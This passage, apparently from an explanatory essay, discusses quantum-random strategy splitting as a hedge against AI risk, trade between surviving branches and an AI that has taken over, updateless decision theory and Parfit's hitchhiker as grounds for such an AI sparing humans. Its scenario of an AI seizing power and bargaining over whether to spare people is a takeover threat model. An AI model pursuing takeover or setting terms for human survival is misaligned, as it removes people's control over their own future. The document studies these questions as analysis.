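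In May 2025, a contributor to LessWrong argued that civilisations are in this position, because one survivor might be able to rescue many others. They suggested that people generate a random number on an agreed date. If it fell in the top 5%, everyone would follow the advice of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work and which is extremely pessimistic about AI risk.

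This could greatly improve the terms of a trade. Suppose exactly one of two strategies works, with a 60% chance that it is A and a 40% chance that it is B.

| Plan | Expected share of branches that win | Share that wins if B is the right strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Follow A everywhere | 60% | 0% |
| Follow B in 5% of branches | 59% | 5% |
| Follow B in half the branches | 50% | 50% |

Following B in 5% of branches lowers the expected share of winners by one percentage point. In return, there are always enough winners to trade with. If B is right, the winners have to give up just over 19 planets for each one they save, but if every branch had followed A, there would be no winners. The random number must come from a quantum process, because a number that a computer calculates from a fixed starting point would be the same in every branch. People must also follow B when the number selects it,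 even if they think B is a mistake.

*Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention* considers a similar proposal. One commenter objected that dividing up the world can't raise the expected value of the future, and the table shows the same thing. Another thought there were so many branches that splitting was astronomically unlikely to affect whether any survive. That is a strong objection for anyone who only wants humanity to survive somewhere. It matters less for trade, because the price depends on the total weight of the winning branches, not just on whether there are any.

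According to the 2025 proposal itself, anyone who wants as many happy lives as possible should reject it, because it lowers the expected number. It appeals more to people who care about how the average life goes, or who especially want to avoid a future in which every civilisation fails.

### If there is only one world

A person who believes in many branches still needs a reason to treat branch weights as probabilities, since every outcome happens. In *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, Greaves (2003) argues that she should care about all her future branches, and that the weights measure how much she should care about each. This works well for someone deciding before a split. An AI that has taken over needs a further reason to care about the winners, because their branch has already separated from its own. One such reason is the updateless rule that it should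 keep following the policy that looked best beforehand.

If there is only one world, the winners and the losers can't both exist as outcomes of the same history. The physical chance of winning then replaces the branch weight, and it can still be far from anyone's credence. Someone could be 50% sure of success when the chance was 2⁻⁷⁵ from the start. The dispute about the price therefore doesn't depend on many worlds, but the trade is harder to justify with only one world because nobody in another branch is rescued.

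The plan to pay one AI with a randomly chosen goal also relies on winners in other branches to pay the rest. If there is only one world, just one AI gets paid. Matolcsi thought that anyone who rejected the multiverse should go back to the simulation offer, which requires only that the AI think it is probably simulated. Another commenter answered that an updateless AI with a reasonable prior would accept even if there were no simulations or other branches, and Matolcsi deferred to this.

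Such an AI would give up a real planet for the sake of a world that never came about. A commenter who cared only about the real world saw no reason to do that. Someone else found this attitude puzzling. If you care only about the real world, your later self shares your aims and knows more, so it seems odd ever to want to overrule its decisions.

The first commenter replied with Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her once there. In the desert he wants to be someone who will pay, but by the time he reaches the cash machine he is safe and would do better to keep the money. He can want to bind his later self even if he cares only about his own world, but only because he can commit before the driver decides. An AI that cares only about the real world could likewise commit to sparing people while the contest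 was still undecided, if it already existed and its makers could tell it was sincere, but it would gain nothing by making the promise after it had won.
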